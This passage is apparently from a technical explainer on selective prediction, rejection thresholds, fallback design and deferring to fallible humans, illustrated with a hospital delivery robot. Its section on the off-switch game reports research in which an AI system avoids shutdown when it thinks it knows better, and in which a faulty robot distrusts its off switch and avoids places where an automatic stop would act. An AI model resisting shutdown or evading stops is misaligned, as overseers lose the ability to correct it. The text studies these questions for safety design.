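So far the selection function has been a threshold on the predictor's own confidence. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri) instead trains two functions together, one to predict and one to reject. Training minimises a smooth upper bound on the total loss, where each wrong answer adds 1, each rejection adds c and each right answer adds 0.

Their reason is that a simple predictor can be confident where it is unreliable, which they illustrate with a one-dimensional example. A hospital version would be a robot that labels an obstacle a person if it is taller than 1.2 metres and a trolley otherwise, with confidence that grows with the distance from 1.2 metres. The robot is most confident in its trolley labels near floor level, but below half a metre it cannot tell a low trolley from a person lying on the floor. Rejecting everything up to half a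 metre for low confidence would mean rejecting everything up to 2.4 metres. A separate rejector could learn to reject only obstacles below half a metre.

If the robot knew the true class probabilities, a separate rejector could not improve on Chow's rule. A rejector can help when the predictor is too simple to represent those probabilities, or estimates them badly, and the rejector can learn where the predictor makes mistakes.

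Cortes and colleagues compared their method, which uses a separate rejector, with an earlier confidence-based one on seven small data sets. With a rejection cost of c = 0.25, their method had a lower average cost on six, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On a diabetes data set, it reduced the cost from 0.241 to 0.171 but rejected 70% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the earlier method. When set to reject 70% as well, the earlier method misclassified 11.2% of the remaining cases, compared with 4.3% for theirs. On the liver data set, their method rejected 98% of cases at a cost of 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 for rejecting everything.

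These models were simpler than modern neural networks, so the results don't show how much a separate rejector would improve a large network with good confidence scores. *SelectiveNet* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks by training the predictor and selector as one network to minimise risk at a required coverage.

Thresholding is more flexible than training a rejector. If the hospital changes the cost of a halt, the designer can move the threshold, while a rejector trained for the old cost may need retraining. This flexibility also complicates comparisons, because moving the threshold on a confidence score changes its coverage, but a model trained to abstain has only one level of coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore sets the threshold so that both systems have the same coverage, then compares their risks.

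### Scores for a whole curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and for the ten obstacles it is about 0.153. Franc and colleagues point out that the AURC is the expected selective risk if the required coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Half the weight therefore falls on coverages below 50%, which are impractical for a hospital because the robot would leave most of its decisions to porters.

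*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. An error on the most confident case counts at every coverage, including those where the system accepts only a handful of cases. With ten cases, that error adds 0.293 to the AURC, while an error on the least confident case adds 0.01. As a result, the AURC can improve even when both the accuracy and the ranking get worse.

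This also happens with real data. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10 and found that the one with better accuracy and a better ranking had the worse AURC. The cause was a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all cases, not just the accepted ones. An error ranked first out of ten cases then adds 0.10, and one ranked last still adds 0.01. Among thirteen confidence scores, switching to the AUGRC changed the top three on five of six data sets.

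Traub and colleagues still favour averaging over thresholds for comparing methods in general. For a particular application, they recommend evaluating the chosen threshold, and they suggest using only part of the area if some coverages are irrelevant. This division is reasonable, but neither area includes a penalty for declining a case. Suppose a second robot also mislabels three of ten obstacles, but its errors come first, ninth and tenth in order of confidence.

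| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.324 |
| Average in the AUGRC style | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Lowest total cost if an error costs 3 halts | 6 | 5 |
| Lowest total cost if an error costs 10 halts | 7 | 10 |

The first robot does better on both areas. But if an error is as bad as three halts, the second does better, because it can accept eight obstacles with one error. If an error is as bad as ten halts, the second robot does best by declining everything. A designer who knows how bad an error is relative to a halt should compare total losses directly.

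*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) assigns a utility to correctly abstaining and uses that utility to score a language model's decisions.

### When the cases change

The guarantees and scores above assume that the cases in use resemble the sample. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measured the curve on cases that don't, using CIFAR-10 images with five levels of artificial corruption and cancer images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Accuracy at each coverage fell further below that of a perfect ranking as the cases differed more from the sample. The classifiers made more mistakes with high confidence, so declining the least confident cases removed fewer errors.

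In one test, Priye and colleagues applied a certified rule to requests to a digital assistant, some of them outside the topics it could handle. The rule's target was normally at least 90% correct answers. Out-of-scope requests made up about 6% of the data used to build and certify the rule. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, only 75.3% of the accepted answers were correct. Correcting for the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%.

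When the right answers change but the requests look the same, the problem is harder to fix because there is no change in the inputs to correct for. With a shift of 5%, recalibrating on newly labelled examples brought the share of right answers back to 91.3% but roughly halved the coverage. With a shift of 10%, the recalibrated system declined everything. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

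A system that declines every case makes no errors, so it would satisfy a limit on errors alone. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) prevents this by assigning infinite risk to zero coverage and setting both a minimum coverage and a maximum risk. Its certificates can account for a change in the mix of inputs if there are unlabelled examples from the new setting, the expected loss on any given input stays the same, and no input becomes more than a set number of times as common as before.

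### An agent's choices change its next cases

For an agent, coverage is the share of steps it takes unaided. But a risk–coverage curve assumes a fixed set of cases, while an agent's choices partly determine which states it meets next. Researchers call it feedback covariate shift when a policy learned from earlier data influences the data that follow (*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, 2026). Changing the threshold has a similar effect. If the hospital lowers the robot's required confidence, the robot will drive on where it used to wait for a porter, and will then meet states that are rare in its old records.

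*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models how evaluation on fixed records can mislead. In the model, each mistake takes the robot further from the states it was trained on and raises its error rate by a constant amount. Suppose the delivery robot starts with an error rate of 1% per step, and each error adds two percentage points. From fixed records, we would expect one error in 100 steps, but when the robot acts on its own decisions, the expected number is about 3.1.

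The records can also make the robot look worse than it is. If the porter who answers a halt puts the robot back on a clear route, its next few decisions may be easier than the recorded ones.

In principle, a designer can correct for the change by reweighting the old records. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) splits the weight into two factors: how much more often the new policy takes an action in a given state, and how much more often it visits that state. The second factor is 1 for a single decision from the same starting states, but later in a run it usually isn't, and the designer has to estimate it. Multiplying the action ratios over a whole run avoids that estimate but quickly becomes unstable. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, a 50-step run gets a weight of about 117, so a few records can dominate the result.

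Some outcomes are also missing, because when the robot halts, nobody sees what would have happened if it had continued. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem, known as selective labels, together with a change in the mix of cases. In tests on intensive-care records, their estimate of a model's risk in a new setting was more accurate than estimates that corrected for only one of the two problems. Such corrections still need some overlap between old and new decisions. If the robot always halted at a certain kind of obstacle, its records cannot show how safely it would have continued. Running the agent at each candidate threshold, in simulation or under supervision, is therefore better than calculating the whole curve from one set of records.

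*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts selective prediction to whole runs. The agent learns from recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, and of the same expert's states alone in a new environment. The method keeps every policy that fits the recorded actions, chooses one to run and selects a small set of the others as validators. The agent continues while all the validators would take the same action and stops at the first disagreement. This resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule of declining whenever the remaining candidates disagree.

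Two measures replace coverage and selective risk. The stopping rate is the share of runs in the training environment that the agent stops early, and the regret is how much more cost it incurs than the expert before stopping in the new environment. Goel and colleagues prove that both become small with enough recordings. If the designer treated each step as a separate prediction, the number of recordings needed for the guarantee would grow with the square of the run's length. Their method avoids this, but it still needs more recordings when the total cost of a run can be higher or there are more possible policies.

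The hospital could use this method for planned building works by recording a skilled operator driving the robot through the altered corridors, but it could not record a hazard that nobody expected. The regret also excludes everything that happens after the agent stops, so an agent that stops in a doorway and blocks a trolley has the same regret as one that stops safely against the wall.

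## What the fallback costs and how that sets the tolerable false-alarm rate

A robot that stops in a doorway causes more trouble than one that pulls in against the wall, so it should need stronger evidence before it stops. So far, the cost of a needless halt, c_F, has been fixed at 1. But the designer chooses the fallback, and changing it changes both c_F and the best threshold.

### What makes up the cost of a needless halt

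A needless halt has four costs. The medicines arrive late, the robot loses working time, someone has to restart it, and a stationary robot can be dangerous, for example if it blocks a resuscitation team. Suppose restarting accounts for 0.4 of the unit, delay for 0.3, lost work for 0.2 and danger for 0.1. Letting a porter clear the alarm remotely by camera would then reduce the total cost more than any other single change, because it would remove most of the restarting cost and some of the delay. It would also take up some of the porter's attention, a cost covered in the next section.

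Published evaluations usually omit some of these effects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats needless interventions as lost availability, which includes delay and lost work but not danger or restarting. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), most studies of monitors stop at the warning and don't investigate what should happen next. The usual fallback for complex vehicles is to hand control to a human driver or brake hard, and the survey warns that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

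Restarting can also be harder than stopping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, gives the example of a robot that is carrying a mug when something goes wrong. It can set the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Before resuming, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the task still makes sense.

### A cheaper halt and a lower threshold

The table shows the best threshold for the delivery robot at three values of c_F. Everything else stays the same: a miss costs 500, and one state in 1,000 is novel.

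| Cost of a needless halt | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 17% | 2% | 0.027 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 4% | 10% | 0.093 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.216 |

The robot's acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on how much a halt costs. With the cheapest halt, it should raise 27 times as many false alarms as with the most expensive one, but those false alarms would cost the hospital about a quarter as much in total.

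The hospital could also get the miss rate down to 2% by keeping the full stop and lowering the threshold to 0.96, with each extra halt costing one unit. Over 100,000 decisions, this would prevent about eight misses, saving roughly 4,100 units, but add about 12,600 needless halts. The average cost per decision would rise from 0.093 to 0.178 units. With the lower-cost fallback, the average at the same threshold is 0.027 units, less than a sixth as much.

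To bring the cost down to 0.027 with a better detector instead, engineers would have to move the means of the two bell curves from 3 to about 4.1 standard deviations apart. That would raise the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.998, while the best detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* averaged 0.958. With the better detector, however, the robot would halt needlessly in only 1.3% of familiar states instead of 17%. With both improvements, the average cost would be about 0.008.

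These figures assume that the lower-cost fallback prevents as much harm as a full stop, and that the total cost is the sum of the costs of each interruption. A false-alarm rate of 17% means about 17 interruptions in a delivery of 100 decisions. If each one delays the robot by a few seconds, the hospital may not notice, but if together they make the robot miss its slot in the lift, 0.1 is too low for c_F.

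### When stopping is dangerous too

Any danger that stopping creates in familiar states is part of c_F. In novel states, the danger of stopping reduces the miss cost, c_M, because stopping is less of an improvement over continuing. Suppose the robot tends to notice the oxygen hose only when a wheel is already on it, so that stopping cuts off a patient's supply. Continuing still costs 501.

| Cost of halting in a novel state | c_M | Best threshold | Novel states caught | Units saved by the detector per 100,000 decisions |
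|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.73 | 90% | 40,700 |
| 401 | 100 | 2.27 | 77% | 6,500 |
| 491 | 10 | 3.03 | 49% | 370 |
| 500 | 1 | 3.80 | 21% | 14 |
| 501 or more | 0 or less | never halt | 0% | 0 |

As the fallback gets worse, the threshold rises and the detector saves less, until the best policy is to ignore it. This happens sooner with a crude detector. The warning light in the section on the Neyman–Pearson criterion turned red 100 times as often in novel states as in familiar ones. If c_M is below about 10, the robot should drive on even when the light is red.

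Better detection can't solve the problem of a high halting cost. When halting costs 401 units, the existing detector saves 6,500 units and a perfect one would save 10,000. With a safe place to stop, the existing detector would save 40,700.

### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) deals with this problem by changing how the agent behaves before any alarm. The paper's example is a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails. Landing is safe over a field but not over a busy road, so the drone must always keep a safe landing place within reach.

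In this model, a neural network estimates the system's state from camera images, and on novel images the estimate can be wrong by any amount. A few simpler measurements, such as speed, stay reliable but don't reveal the whole state.

The method relies on a *recovery set*. This is a set of safe states that the system can remain in indefinitely using only the reliable measurements. Formally, X_R is a recovery set for a recovery policy π_R if

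f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) is in X_R for every x in X_R and every possible disturbance w,

where g(x) is the reliable measurement in state x, and f gives the next state. For the drone, the states in which it has landed and is not moving form a recovery set, and the recovery policy is to keep the motors off. It doesn't need to see anything to stay there.

The drone also has to be able to reach the recovery set. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans each time:

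- a normal plan that pursues the task;
- a fallback plan that uses only the reliable measurements and ends in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps.

The fallback plan must stay safe under every disturbance and every estimation error within a tolerated bound. Both plans must begin with the same action so that, if the alarm sounds at the next step, the controller can continue with the fallback plan it made one step earlier, when the estimate was still good.

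Sinha and colleagues prove that the system then never leaves its safe states if a fallback plan exists at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first estimation error above the bound. The designer chooses the bound. A looser bound makes the system more cautious in normal operation because its plans must allow for larger errors, while a tighter one triggers the fallback more often.

Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration. From each calibration run they use only the first step at which the error exceeds the bound, so it doesn't matter that successive steps are correlated. If n of the runs contain such a fault, the probability that the monitor misses a fault in a new run is at most

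δ + 1/(n + 1),

where δ is a risk level that the designer sets. If conditions change between calibration and use, the limit rises by the total variation distance between the two distributions of faults. The guarantee holds however poor the novelty score is. A useless score would meet it by raising the alarm nearly all the time, so the quality of the detector affects only the number of needless halts.

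They first tested the planning on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. In one test, the drone had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a road, with safe landing areas on both sides. It kept the near landing area within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it found a path from which it could reach the far one. A comparison controller flew normally, looked for a fallback only after its vision failed, and crash-landed on the strip.

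The second simulation tested the whole system on an aircraft taxiing down a runway in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The aircraft had to stay within six metres of the centre line. A network estimated its position and heading after training on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test conditions also included bad weather such as rain and snow. The novelty score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

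Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed within its limit at every risk tolerance, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have left the runway without it.

So the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway in up to a fifth of those runs. There were still almost no false alarms, because the false-alarm rate counts only runs in which the estimation error never exceeded the bound. An error can exceed the bound without causing an accident, just as a state can be novel and harmless. Someone who cares about accidents would count those stops as needless too.

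Fallback-Safe MPC lowers the cost of halting in a novel state but slightly raises the cost of ordinary work, since the drone slows down before the road even when nothing is wrong. If the hospital robot always kept a clear stretch of wall within reach, and this cut the cost of halting in a novel state from 401 to 1, the average cost per decision would fall by about 0.34. The robot should drive this way if the detours and slower pace add less than that to the average cost.

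The method needs a recovery set, which not every system has, and enough calibration runs that contain faults. It also never returns to normal operation after an alarm, so every false alarm ends the task.

### Later work on fallbacks

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a taxiing aircraft slows down a little more each time its detector flags an image, and the normal controller takes over again once an image looks safe. A single false alarm therefore delays the aircraft only briefly, but repeated alarms can bring it to a stop.

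In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), the designer describes safe fallbacks in words, such as landing on "empty flat roofs" or parking on "vacant road shoulders", and the system looks for suitable places and plans a route to one. It also has to avoid hazards that come from a combination of things, such as a person on a ladder, even though a person or a ladder alone may be harmless to pass.

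Some falls happen too fast for a search. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) has a walking humanoid robot switch to a balancing controller when a learned monitor is very uncertain or predicts that the robot can't recover. In simulation, the monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking, and switching reduced falls at every push strength tested. Under the hardest pushes, the monitor confidently predicted failure an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground.

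In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a robot failed 18 of 40 real trials of a reel-packing task. The monitor detected 15 of the failures, and a predefined recovery succeeded in 13. Perfect recovery would have raised that to 15, and perfect detection with the same recovery rate would have raised it to about 16, so perfecting either would have helped almost equally. The monitor triggered no needless recoveries, but with only 40 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial.

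### Several fallbacks, several thresholds

When an agent can slow down as well as stop, it needs more than one threshold. If an action costs F in a familiar state and N in a novel one, its expected cost when the probability of novelty is p is

(1 − p)·F + p·N.

Plotted against p, this is a straight line. The agent should always take the action whose line is lowest, and it should switch from one action to another where their lines cross. For a milder action a and a stronger action b, the crossing is at odds of

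p/(1 − p) = (F_b − F_a)/(N_a − N_b).

If a is "continue" and b is "halt", this is the familiar c_F/c_M.

Suppose the delivery robot can also slow to a crawl. Crawling has a cost of 0.1 in a familiar state and 51 in a novel one, where the low speed reduces the damage and gives people time to intervene.

| Action | Cost in a familiar state | Cost in a novel state | Best when the novelty score is |
|---|---|---|---|
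| Continue | 0 | 501 | below 1.00 |
| Slow to a crawl | 0.1 | 51 | between 1.00 and 2.46 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | above 2.46 |

Over 100,000 decisions in use, the robot stops needlessly about 690 times instead of 4,170, and slows down needlessly about 15,200 times. The average cost falls from 0.093 to 0.047. If slowing down were its only fallback, the average cost would be 0.076, so the hospital gains from having both fallbacks.

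An intermediate fallback is useful only if it has a lower expected cost than continuing or stopping at the probability of novelty where those two are equal. For the robot, that probability is 1/501, where continuing and stopping both have an expected cost of 1. A crawl that costs 0.1 in familiar states is therefore useful only if it costs less than 451 in novel ones. If crawling over the hose did almost as much damage as driving over it at full speed, the robot should switch directly from continuing to stopping.

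Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, give an example from software testing. They build "Bellman language models", in which a controller handles recurring decisions by rules worked out in advance and leaves the rest to a language model. One of their tasks is to deal with failed automated tests at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A failure may be a regression, meaning that a change to the code broke something, or intermittent, meaning that the test sometimes fails for no lasting reason. The controller can rerun the test for more evidence. When that is no longer worth the price, it has three choices, with costs in developer time:

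| Action | If it is a regression | If it is intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the failure as intermittent | 2 hours | 0 |
| Escalate to a person | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Undo the code change | 0 | 1 hour |

Let b be the probability of a regression. The expected time lost is 2b hours for marking the failure as intermittent, 1 − b hours for undoing the change, and 0.25 hours for escalating. Marking and escalating lose equal time at b = 0.125, and undoing and escalating do at b = 0.75, so the controller should escalate between those values. If it couldn't escalate, it would switch from marking to undoing at b = 1/3, where each loses 40 minutes on average. Escalating would therefore never be the best choice if it took more than 40 minutes.

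#### How much a wrong probability can cost

Vatsa and Eiers also put a limit on the harm from a wrong estimate. If the true probability is b and the agent acts on b̂, its expected cost is higher than the best possible by at most

|b̂ − b| · (largest difference between the slopes of two cost lines).

This holds because the agent picks an action that is at least as good as any other at b̂. As the probability moves from b̂ to b, another action can improve relative to it no faster than the difference between their slopes. If no threshold lies between b̂ and b, the agent still takes the right action, so the error causes no loss.

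In the test example, the slopes are 2, 0 and −1, so the largest difference is 3. Estimating 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 does no harm, because escalating is best at both. Estimating 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 leads the controller to undo the change, which loses 18 minutes on average, whereas escalating would have lost 15. The estimation error therefore adds 3 minutes, within the bound of 18.

This kind of error occurred in practice. When the uncalibrated controller was most confident of a regression, it was right in 51 of 71 cases, or 72%, just below the 75% that justifies undoing a change. On 169 test failures, calibration reduced the average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16, but a simple rule, rerunning the test once and then escalating, cost $13.23. The difference between the calibrated controller and the simple rule was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that calibration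 helped, but not that the controller was better than the rule.

The bound is much less reassuring when one kind of error is very harmful. For the delivery robot with a single fallback, the slopes of "continue" and "stop" differ by 501. An error of 0.1 in the probability could therefore do as much harm as up to 50 needless halts, and an error of 0.001 could do half as much harm as one needless halt. The hospital needs accurate probabilities near 0.2%, where it will have very few novel states to check them against.

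### Who sets the price of a miss?

The threshold formulas need a value for c_M. An agent trained on a reward function could take the value from that reward, but the reward may be wrong in a novel state. The delivery robot's reward, for example, has no penalty for rolling over a hose. Under that reward, driving on loses nothing and stopping loses the equivalent of one needless halt, so c_M is −1. With that value, a robot following the rule would never stop for a hose, however certain it was that the state was novel.

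The hospital's figure of 500 came from people, not from the reward. Researchers have proposed ways for the agent to work out such a figure or ask for one.

#### Inferring a range of rewards

Inverse reward design, described in the first section, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that, if her true reward has weights w*, the probability that she writes down weights w̃ is proportional to

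exp(β·E[w*·φ]),

where φ lists the features of the robot's path in the test environment when it follows w̃, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. A written reward is therefore likely if it leads to behaviour in the tests that she would really like.

Suppose one feature counts the hoses that the robot rolls over. If the tests contained no hoses, this feature is always zero, and the true weight on hoses has no effect on the formula. After seeing the written reward, the robot therefore still believes about hoses only what the designer told it to assume beforehand. If she let the harm from a hose range evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, the average would be zero, and a robot that planned for the average would drive on. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst reward in the range, which here makes c_M about 999.

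The method usefully identifies which costs the robot can't rely on. But the designer still sets the size of c_M through the range she allows, and a wider range makes the robot more cautious without any new evidence about hoses.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. The choice of reference point determines the robot's fallback. For example, if its starting position counts as zero under every candidate reward, the robot will tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features of the robot's behaviour in the test environment as the reference point, which makes the robot fall back on behaving as it did there.

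In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava simulations, the method worked less well when the reward depended on the labels from a terrain classifier. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, so it was harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour in the tests and to work out how uncertain that reward was. They also acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related idea, training the agent against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one.

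#### Letting a person decide

The agent can also leave the price to someone who knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that has an action in mind but doesn't know its value U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is better than the best alternative by

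min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates that driving on has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a needless halt, worth 1 unit, and a 0.1% chance of doing 500 units of damage. On average, driving on is worth 0.499 units and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.999, so the robot should ask if asking loses less than 0.5 units. In the game itself, waiting loses nothing. If the robot treated its reward as final, it would assign the damage zero probability and gain nothing by asking.

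People make mistakes, so the result needs a correction. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices closely track the action's value. The second is what overruling would cost if she did it at random. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, for instance, should not offer the child an off switch.

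A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

#### Objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may have good reason not to ask. It might not value information, for example if it is especially averse to bad outcomes and fears being misled. The answer may also be wrong. In his example, an assistant believes that booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without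 asking.

The 1.2% figure depends on the assistant having little to lose. For the delivery robot in the last example, if asking costs nothing, it remains the better choice until the porter is wrong about a third of the time. If asking costs 0.4 units, the limit is about 7%. When the possible loss is large, deferring is therefore worthwhile at much higher rates of human error, as long as the robot believes the loss is possible.

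Neth's more serious objection is that the robot's prior beliefs about what people want are presumably just as hard to get right as the reward. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward, but once answers can be misleading, whether the robot defers depends on those prior beliefs. The same objection applies to the range of rewards in inverse reward design.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that even when the human always chooses rationally, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI system avoid being switched off if it knows things that she doesn't.

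In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in the reward model of 10% of robots, so that they count a loss as a gain. In half of those cases the loss is real and reduces the reward by 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No run can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that obeying it would be a mistake. If the robot instead stops automatically when told to, the human can achieve an average of 0.9.

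An alternative is to keep safety out of the ordinary reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards ranked by priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. This suits actions that a designer can list, such as disabling the off switch. Applying it to all misses would amount to making c_M infinite, so a robot that could never be quite sure its surroundings were familiar would never move.

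For the hospital, Carey's result favours an alarm that stops the robot directly, with a c_M that people have set, over one that the robot weighs against its reward. But he also finds that a faulty robot that knows about an automatic stop will avoid the places where the stop works, if it can. The hospital would therefore have to make sure the alarm and brakes work on every route the robot can take.

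## Handing over to a person who also makes mistakes

After an alarm stops the robot, a porter comes to look and decides whether it should go on. In most of the calculations so far, the porter is always right and always free. Real porters misjudge some obstacles, have other work to do and get tired, so the cost of handing over varies with the case and the time of day.

### When a fallible helper is worth asking

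Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replace that price with two amounts: the loss from the helper's decision on the case, and a fixed price for asking. They call this learning to defer. If s is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it decides for itself, the loss on a case is

(1 − s)·(machine's loss) + s·(helper's loss + price of asking).

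The system should defer when the helper's expected loss plus the penalty for asking is lower than the system's own expected loss. If the helper's expected loss is the same on every case, the designer can add it to the penalty, which gives Chow's rule again.

Suppose a wrong decision incurs a loss of 100 and asking a person incurs a loss of 1. If a machine has a 5% chance of being wrong, its expected loss from deciding for itself is 5. Asking a person who errs 3% of the time has an expected loss of 3 + 1 = 4, so the machine should ask. If the person errs 4.5% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 5.5, so the machine should decide for itself, even though the person is more accurate. The machine should ask only if its error probability exceeds the person's by more than the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error, which here is one percentage point.

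These error rates have to apply to the case at hand, because averages can mislead. Suppose half of the delivery robot's difficult obstacles are in dark corridors, where the porter sees no better than the robot, and the rest are half-open doors, which the porter judges well.

| | Robot's error rate | Porter's error rate | Expected loss if the robot decides | Expected loss if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
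| Obstacle in a dark corridor | 20% | 20% | 20 | 21 |
| Half-open door | 5% | 1% | 5 | 2 |

The porter errs 10.5% of the time on average, so a designer using Chow's rule might set the loss for a rejection at 11.5. The robot would then ask about the dark corridors and decide about the doors itself, when it should do the opposite. Its average loss would be 13, worse than never asking (12.5) or always asking (11.5). If the designer instead used the porter's error rate for each kind of obstacle, the average loss would be 11.

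In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

They tested the idea on criminal-justice and health-insurance records, using a second classifier as the helper and giving it information that the model lacked. In one test, they reversed the helper's decisions 30% of the time for one group, younger defendants or male patients, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to defer less often for that group, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the helper alone. A person's mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern, so the test shows that the method can find this kind of weakness, but not how much it would gain with real helpers.

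### Training on a record of the helper's decisions

A count of wrong decisions is hard to minimise directly, because small adjustments to a model usually leave the count unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss, provided the model is flexible enough and has enough data. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived a consistent surrogate for deferring to an expert in problems with any number of labels.

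Their classifier has one output for each label and an extra one for "defer". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. On a training case whose right label is y, the loss is

−log(share of y) − [1 if the helper was right, otherwise 0]·log(share of "defer").

Training always raises the share of the right label, but it raises the share of "defer" only on cases that the helper got right. Let η be the probability of the most likely label and h the probability that the helper is right. When the training loss is at its minimum, that label's share is η/(1 + h) and the share of "defer" is h/(1 + h). The system chooses the larger, so it defers when the helper is more likely to be right than that label. If η is 95% and h is 97%, the shares are 0.482 and 0.492, so the system defers.

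This version assigns no cost to questions. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general loss that allows any cost for each option. If an error had a cost of 100 and a question a cost of 1, the system would in effect compare 95% with 96%.

The method requires a record of whether the helper was right on each training case, but no theory of how the helper thinks or what the helper can see. If the helper has answered only some of the cases, Mozannar and Sontag train another model to predict whether the helper would be right on the rest. They tried this on CIFAR-10 photographs, using the answers of a typical human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. They had human answers for only 5,000 of the 55,000 training images. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and handed over 48% of the images. A simpler method, which trained separate models of the task and the helper and then chose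 whichever was more confident, was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the annotator alone.

Training both parts together can also let a simple classifier concentrate on cases that the helper finds difficult. In simulations with a helper who was expert on one of two groups, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than separate training. But this gain required a variant of the loss that ignored the labels of cases the helper got right. The standard loss did no better than separate training, because it still trained the simple classifier to fit every case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) identifies a related weakness in this family of losses. Even when some model of the chosen type would make the combined system perfect, minimising the loss may not find it.

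Records of the helper's decisions are rarely complete. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of fraud analysts who review perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because the model was unsure about them. A model of the analysts' mistakes, trained on those hard cases, would have to extrapolate to all the others. Leitão and colleagues also warn that a classifier trained to leave some cases to people will handle those cases poorly if the people become unavailable. The hospital would therefore want its robot to stay safely stopped when no porter answers, instead of deciding for itself.

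The gap in the records is worse for novel states, because they are rare and we can infer little from a porter's skill with trolleys and doors about how well he would judge an oxygen hose.

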